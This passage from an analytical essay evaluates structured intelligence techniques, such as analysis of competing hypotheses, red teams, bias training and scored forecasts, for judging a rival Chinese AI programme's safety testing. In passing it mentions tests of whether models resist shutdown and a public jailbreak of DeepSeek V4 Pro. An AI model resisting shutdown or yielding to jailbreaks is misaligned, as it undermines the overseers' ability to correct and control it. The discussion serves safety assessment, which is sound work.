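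The players should therefore have that argument with each other. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the usual advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, and 103 second-year students forecast the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how the people involved would see things. This did not make their forecasts more accurate. When groups of novices instead took the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. A quarrel over a testing budget may be harder to simulate than those conflicts, because outsiders don't know which officials take part or how much power each has.

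Imagining another person's view can even do harm. Eyal, Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* on whether telling people to adopt someone else's perspective helps them understand that person. According to Nautilus, the researchers concluded that perspective-taking tended to lower accuracy, if it had any effect, while making people more confident. One of them explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* that if people start with a mistaken belief about the other side, thinking carefully about its perspective only magnifies the consequences. Some of the tests involved reading emotions from photographs of faces, which is very different from predicting what a ministry will do, but the warning still applies to a red team whose players know little about China.

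Red-team analysis is meant to counter mirror-imaging, but the bias returns if American players rely on their own instincts in Chinese roles. The recklessness claim can also influence the exercise if a player assumes that a Chinese general should be played as reckless. The choice of texts affects the outcome too. Players who read only Chen's essay will probably favour political tests, while those who read only TC260's passages on models that resist shutdown will probably favour hidden tests.

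Eyal and colleagues recommended getting another person's perspective directly. Nobody can interview the director of a secret programme, but a former Chinese official or weapons engineer could tell the players where their reasoning looks foreign. Analysts can use the results to reconsider their hypotheses and scores, but they shouldn't add the red team's conclusion to the matrix as evidence, because the players have learned nothing new about what the programme does.

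### Indicators

The last step of ACH asks analysts to name the future events that would change their minds. Heuer thought that doing this in advance makes it harder to explain those events away when they happen. The most diagnostic events make the best indicators. For the imagined programme, they might include these:

| Future event | Makes more likely | Makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The programme holds back a finished system because it resisted shutdown in a test | Hidden tests | Little testing |
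| It hires hundreds of people to review political answers and closes its only laboratory for testing agents | Political tests | Hidden tests |
| It publishes dated test results for a named system, including failures | Published tests | Hidden tests |
| An attack that has been public for months works on several of its systems | Little testing | Hidden tests |

The government might open a safety institute, sign an international declaration or give another speech about human control under any of the four hypotheses, so these events would be less useful for telling the hypotheses apart, even though they would get more attention.

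Each indicator also needs a date and a note on whether outsiders would see the event if it happened. From abroad, a system held back after a failed test could look just like one delayed by a shortage of chips.

Indicators are meant to stop analysts from fitting each new event into what they already believe. But analysts may choose signs of care that they know from home, such as a chief safety officer or a published safety policy. A careful programme that lacks these signs will then look reckless, while a careless one that has them may look like a Western laboratory. A rival that learns what is on the list could also stage the signs that are easiest to fake.

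Even with a good list, analysts can disagree afterwards about what an event showed. One who believes the rival is reckless can attribute a system's delay to a chip shortage, and one who believes the rival tests in secret can dismiss a successful attack as bad luck. It would help if they agreed in writing beforehand on what each event would mean and how much it would change their estimates.

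## Do structured techniques and bias training improve judgement?

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process", although there was very little experimental evidence for this when his book came out. Researchers have since tested ACH, training against bias, and ways of correcting analysts' probability estimates afterwards. The participants dealt with invented tribes, graffiti and an explosion on a battleship. No published study seems to have tested these methods on judgements of a foreign AI programme, so the results apply there only as far as the reasoning is similar.

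### Early tests of ACH

Robert Folker of the US Air Force published one of the first experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he found that ACH offered a significant advantage over less formal approaches. But Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), called the results mixed because ACH had helped analysts solve one problem but not another.

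Cheikes and colleagues, mainly from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 24 employees of a large research company. The study is often cited under Paul Lehner's name because of a later journal version. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, and half of them used ACH. The three possible causes were that a crew member rammed the powder too hard, friction made a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. The first 30 items favoured ramming and sabotage. Later items counted against both, so friction ended with the best support by the researchers' own scoring.

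ACH did not clearly help people change their minds. Participants divided 100 points among the three causes after each batch of evidence. With ACH, the average for friction rose from 23 to 32 points, and without ACH it fell from 30 to 29. With so few participants, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Ramming still had the most points in both groups.

Participants treated evidence against an explanation as support for it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Their bias was giving extra weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. The researchers measured this as the correlation between confidence in an explanation and the rating of the next evidence for it, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among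 people who had worked as analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, which was not a significant difference.

ACH seemed to help the novices and make no difference to the experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. But each of the four groups had only five or seven people. The ACH users also rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated it all at the end, which might explain part of the gap.

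The experiment was partly an attempt to repeat an earlier one, in which US Army analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. Their confidence tended to rise whatever their first guess had been, and they sometimes dismissed contrary evidence as deception. American analysts also dismissed contrary evidence about Iraq's aluminium tubes as deception.

In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reported that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. The sample was 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024).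 The possibility that someone was lying had the most effect on how participants viewed a piece of information. ACH might have had a modest benefit that a sample of 46 was too small to detect.

### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

The most informative test of ACH is by Mandel and colleagues, who also criticised ACH's scoring rule. They recruited 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, who were about to take a course that included ACH. A randomly chosen half learned ACH first and used it in the experiment. The other half used whatever method they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

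The analysts read about a man captured in an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also learned 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For instance, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the others. He had taken a truth serum, which ruled out deception. The analysts then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

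If the 12 facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities as 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. The researchers averaged how far each analyst's four probabilities were from these, so an error of 0.26 means the probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
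| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the right order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each fact was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The ACH group had a larger average error, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could have been chance. If it was real, an analyst picked at random from the ACH group would have a 62% chance of being less accurate than one picked from the other group.

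Both groups did badly. Random numbers between 0 and 100% would have given an error of 0.33. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of only about 0.14, better than either group's average. The analysts did badly mainly because their probabilities added up to far more than 100%, a common mistake when people judge several possibilities one by one. The same analysts gave sensible totals when asked only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe.

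ACH did make its users much better at telling which facts were useful, probably because it makes them compare each fact with every hypothesis. But this did not improve their probability estimates. In the group without ACH, the people who best recognised useful facts also tended to be more accurate, while in the ACH group there was almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues suspected that ACH makes analysts work carefully through the evidence row by row, then leaves them with a crude rule for combining it.

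The study was not well suited to detecting a small benefit either. After the researchers corrected each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, shuffling them among the tribes raised the error only from 0.13 to 0.16. The answers therefore contained little information about which tribe was more likely, which left little room for the groups to differ in accuracy.

### How the analysts used ACH

The analysts also wrote down their reasoning. According to *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), these notes showed that just 5 of the 25 ACH users had followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen had added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. The experiment therefore tested what analysts do after half a day of ACH training rather than ACH exactly as Heuer designed it. An agency that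 adopts the technique would probably see its analysts use it in a similar way.

More seriously, only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. The 12 facts alone slightly favour Acanda, with 36% against 33% for Conda, but Conda is the right answer because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda. Nine of 25 analysts with ACH and 8 of 24 without it chose Conda, compared with the quarter who would have been right by guessing.

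An analyst of a rival's AI programme can make the same mistake by noticing that a report of sealed-off computers fits "hidden tests" well, without asking how often such programmes run hidden tests.

The notes gave some support to ACH's other steps. Fifteen ACH users checked whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions, compared with only one of the other analysts. ACH users were also more likely to list all 12 facts.

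Analysts who have never learned ACH may also be less biased than its supporters assume. In a later experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses. About two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The layout of the matrix may matter too. In a companion experiment with 161 volunteers from a British university, those who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them in columns, the layout ACH recommends.

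### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. Their first correction made each person's probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst of the secret Chinese programme gives 50% to political tests, 40% to hidden tests, 20% to little testing and 10% to published tests, for a total of 120%. Taking 5 points off each gives the closest set that adds up to 100%, which is 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%. For the tribes, this correction cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15.

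The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, and the error fell to 0.09. Together, the two steps removed 61% of the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three analysts, so an agency would not need 50 for each question.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because random answers improve in much the same way. Forcing random probabilities to add up to 100% cuts their error from 0.33 to 0.21. Averaging many such sets gives roughly 25% for every tribe and an error of about 0.14, nearly 60% below the original 0.33, without any knowledge of the tribes. Averaging helps because it cancels out extreme answers, and answers near the middle are seldom very wrong.

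But the analysts' average was still better than the random one, at 0.09. Averaging more analysts' answers also steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which did not happen with the random answers. So the analysts had some knowledge, and averaging made it easier to see.

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, but mirror-imaging is often a mistake the whole team shares. In the earlier example of a developer that publishes nothing, an American analyst who assumes that serious testers nearly always publish puts the probability that the developer tests seriously at 9%. If ten colleagues make the same assumption, their average is also 9%, and their agreement may make them more confident. This is a statistical reason to follow Jeremiah's advice and bring in outside experts, provided they don't share the assumption.

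ACH may even reduce the benefit of averaging people's judgements. Karvetski and Mandel described another experiment from 2020 in which people gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The group averages were more accurate before ACH, and the gap grew with group size. This may be because a shared procedure leads everyone to make the same errors.

### Vague evidence

The tribe problem was unusually neat, with exact percentages and a truthful prisoner. Karvetski and Mandel wanted evidence more like what analysts get at work. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, in which one answer was "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with NATO-style ratings, such as "completely reliable" or "reliability cannot be judged". About half the participants used ACH.

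There was no official right answer, so the researchers checked whether participants' conclusions were consistent with their own probability estimates. They asked each participant what probability each phrase or rating meant, then used Bayes' rule to work out what that person should conclude. Participants with ACH were no closer to these answers than those without it. They were also slightly less consistent across two versions of the same case with the roles reversed, although this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

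Both groups were too cautious. After the researchers adjusted each person's answers to add up to 100%, the answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, but under Bayes' rule they should have been 33 points away. The ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. When they thought an informant was as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim still affected their scores about a third as much as a claim from a perfectly reliable informant.

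An analyst judging DeepSeek's private safety tests from a newspaper report with unnamed sources might not be able to tell how reliable those sources are. The analyst might then mark the report "weak" but still count it in the matrix, even if its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

ACH also does little to stop people from counting the same information twice. In the other 2020 experiment that Karvetski and Mandel described, ACH users tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An analyst who gives the South China Morning Post's report and CoinCentral's version separate rows might also count them twice, even after noticing how similar they are.

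### The case for ACH

Supporters of ACH can point out that a laboratory exercise is very different from months of work on a real country. The British analysts received all the hypotheses and relevant facts at the start, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. Such help may be ACH's main value in judging a rival's AI programme, where an analyst might never consider that a careful developer would keep its tests secret. Mandel and colleagues replied that they saw no reason why ACH should work better on harder problems when it had failed on an easy one. That is a reasonable argument about weighing evidence, but it doesn't address whether ACH helps analysts find new hypotheses.

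Very few professional analysts have taken part in these tests. A review described in the notes on Hypothesis counted seven studies of ACH with six separate samples, only three of which included intelligence staff, 69 people in all. The review concluded that no study had shown ACH to improve intelligence analysis overall. The note-taker wondered whether this was partly because Heuer's ideas had already spread and made analysts less biased, even when they weren't using ACH. If so, the experiments would underestimate how much the technique has helped. This is hard to test now because it would require analysts who had never come across those ideas.

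Another reason to use ACH, given in Heuer's chapter, is that it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. This could be valuable even if the technique does not make them more accurate. In the imagined Chinese programme, the ranking of two hypotheses depended on whether a former employee would have heard about a second testing team. A reader who knows how such programmes separate their staff could find the relevant cell in the matrix and correct it, which would not be possible if the analysts had written only "probably political tests".

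The British experiment also tested this benefit, and the results were mixed. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Only one had applied the scores consistently to all the evidence. A reader who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood why many of these analysts reached their conclusions. But the researchers could make this comparison for every ACH user and for only 16 of the 25 other analysts, because the rest had not left a clear enough record. All 16 reached conclusions that were consistent with their recorded reasoning.

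The experiments suggest that ACH can make analysts less accurate, though they don't prove that it does. Teaching it also takes time that analysts could spend learning about the country they assess. Some intelligence professionals nevertheless told Mandel and colleagues that there is nothing to lose by teaching it. An agency could keep the written record and drop the scoring rule. It could ask analysts to list their hypotheses and assumptions, estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and combine the estimates with Bayes' rule. Nobody seems to have tested that exact combination on professional analysts.

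### Training people to notice bias

Heuer doubted that warnings about bias help much, and for a long time the experimental evidence was also discouraging. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported better results from a computer game and a training video. The game put players in situations that tend to produce bias, measured how biased they were, explained their mistakes and let them practise. The video only explained the biases and gave examples. Each person played the game or watched the video once.

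Projection was the closest bias to mirror-imaging that these experiments measured. It is the tendency to assume that other people share one's own feelings, thoughts and values. Participants took tests before the training, immediately after it and 12 weeks later.

The researchers expressed the improvement as d, the difference between average scores before and after training divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.11 means that the average person after training was less biased than about 87% of people had been before it.

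| Training against projection | d straight afterwards | d after 12 weeks | Share of people before training who were more biased than the average person after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.11 | 0.54 | about 71% |
| Video | 0.49 | 0.14 | about 56% |

The game's effect was large at first and had halved after 12 weeks, but it was still useful. The video's effect had almost disappeared, since a share of 50% would mean no change. Practice and personal feedback therefore seem to matter, and an agency that shows its analysts a video about mirror-imaging once a year should not expect much from it.

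The participants were people from Pittsburgh who were easy to recruit, not intelligence analysts. In the tests of projection, they also judged people fairly like themselves. An American who learns not to assume that a neighbour shares their tastes may still assume that a Chinese safety team can delay a release. To judge that team correctly, they would also need to know something about Chinese companies, which the game did not teach.

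A 2019 field test made it more believable that such training carries over to other tasks. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge studied graduate business students who played a game designed to reduce confirmation bias. Because of the course schedule, some played it before working on a business case and others afterwards. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was related to the training. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial theory. This is good evidence about confirmation bias, but the case did not measure projection.

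Training in probability has made intelligence analysts' choices more consistent with their own estimates. In one of Mandel's studies, which Karvetski and Mandel summarised, analysts worked through eight problems, giving probabilities for two alternatives in each and then choosing between them. The share who always chose the alternative they had rated more likely rose from 53% before brief training to 83% after it.

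The training replaced percentages with a tree of imagined cases. For a silent developer, an analyst could picture 100 companies, of which 50 test seriously and 50 don't test. If half of the serious testers publish nothing and the non-testers are all silent, 25 of the 75 silent companies are serious testers, or about 33%. Bayes' rule gave the same answer earlier, but most people find this method much easier to follow. The analyst also has to state how many serious testers stay silent, which is the estimate where mirror-imaging usually occurs.

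### Overcorrection

A technique that reduces one bias can create the opposite one. In ACH, analysts focus on evidence against each hypothesis. The review discussed on Hypothesis warned that this could produce a "disconfirmation bias", an excessive tendency to look for reasons why a hypothesis is wrong. An analyst might then reject a good explanation because of one doubtful report.

The battleship experiment is a small example of a correction making errors less one-sided without making them rarer. Cheikes and colleagues found that when people without ACH misread neutral evidence, they mostly took it as support for an explanation, in 61 of 78 mistakes. With ACH, the mistakes were almost evenly divided, with 53 in favour and 48 against, but they totalled 101, so people had not become better at recognising neutral evidence.

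Training against projection could have a similar effect on judgements of rivals. Suppose that 14 of 20 foreign laboratories test whether their models resist shutdown, as the analyst's own laboratory does. An analyst who assumes that all 20 run such tests is wrong about 6 of them. If training persuades the analyst that foreign laboratories always do things differently, the analyst will be wrong about 14. The training would still look like a complete success on a test that counts only how often people assume similarity. Detecting the problem requires comparing the judgements with what the laboratories do.

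Analysts who assume a rival is reckless also need a different warning from those who assume it is like them, because a lesson on mirror-imaging could encourage a team that already distrusts China to overcorrect, as Team B did. An instructor could reduce this risk by giving each team some cases in which a rival behaved much as the analysts' own side would have and some in which it did not, without revealing in advance which are which.

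### Scored forecasts

Forecasting is one way to compare analysts' beliefs with what happens. Analysts estimate the probability that an event will happen soon, and someone scores the estimates afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, an analyst who said 80% scores 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and a colleague who said 40% scores 0.36. A single score may be luck, but an average over many questions shows who judges well.

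Studies of Canadian intelligence analysts found that their probability estimates matched outcomes well but were too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they had estimated. Mandel and Alan Barnes showed that an organisation could remove much of this error by moving the probabilities further from 50%. That would be risky for questions about foreign AI laboratories, where nobody has a record showing that analysts are too cautious. If they are overconfident, the same adjustment would make their forecasts less accurate.

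In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared conventional intelligence reports with a classified prediction market in which American analysts forecast the same events. The market combined many people's estimates and showed them the result. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than the reports, according to Mandel and colleagues. Mandel later argued that it was too soon to be sure, partly because the reports used words such as "likely" and other people had to turn these into numbers, which may have made the reports less accurate.

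Judgements about AI safety are often too vague to score. Nobody can check a forecast that DeepSeek will "take safety more seriously", but forecasters could answer questions about things that outsiders can see. Three examples are:

- By 31 December 2027, will DeepSeek release the weights of a new flagship model and publish, no later than the same day, the results of a test of whether that model resists shutdown?
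- Will the public jailbreak that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro still work, unchanged, on more than half of the harmful requests in the first independent test of DeepSeek's next flagship model? The question is cancelled if nobody publishes such a test within 90 days of the release.
- By 31 December 2027, will at least four of the nine Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count have published an outside evaluator's results on loss of control for one of their own models?

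People who think Chinese developers are reckless should give low probabilities for the first and third questions and a high one for the second. People who think the developers are careful but secretive might also expect little publication, so only the second question would separate the two groups well, because a company that tests in private would probably fix a known weakness.

Asking the same questions about American companies would also help. Someone who expects OpenAI to fix a published jailbreak and DeepSeek to ignore one may be right, but the scores would show whether the difference was as large as they thought.

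Forecasting can show whose judgement has been good on public questions related to a secret programme, but it can't settle what happens inside the programme, because the answer may never come out. A good record on the public questions is only indirect evidence of good judgement about the secret ones, since someone who predicts DeepSeek's publications well may know little about the Chinese army.

### Language models as analysts

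An agency could also ask a language model to list hypotheses, fill in an ACH matrix or estimate probabilities. No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models judge a rival's AI safety practice well or improve human analysts' judgements of it. The ACH experiments described here all used people.

A language model can read Chinese and English documents side by side, and an agency can ask it the same question hundreds of times to see whether the answer changes. But averaging its answers, like averaging colleagues' judgements, does not correct an assumption they all share. If the model was trained mostly on American writing about China, all its answers may rest on the assumption that careful laboratories publish their tests. Their average would look stable but could still be wrong. An agency should also compare any improvement with the gain from averaging random answers,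 which was almost as large as the gain from averaging the British analysts' answers.

Past cases are a poor way to test a model's judgement because its training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on accounts of India's nuclear tests or Iraq's missing weapons will seem more accurate than the analysts of the time. Questions about future events avoid this problem. Comparing models from different developers would also be useful, particularly when the question concerns one of those developers.

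The name-swapping check suggested earlier for judging incidents could be turned into an experiment with people or models. Researchers would write one description of a laboratory, tell half the participants that it is Chinese and the other half that it is American, and ask them all how likely the laboratory is to test for loss of control. If the average answer were 40% for the Chinese version and 65% for the American one, the label alone would have made a difference of 25 percentage points.

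Some of that difference might not be bias, because silence about safety tests is weaker evidence of carelessness when the laboratory is Chinese. The researchers would do better to describe evidence that means much the same in both countries, such as a laboratory releasing a model without fixing a jailbreak it knew about. They could also describe a laboratory whose real practice later became public, and so check whether the participants had been too harsh or too trusting.
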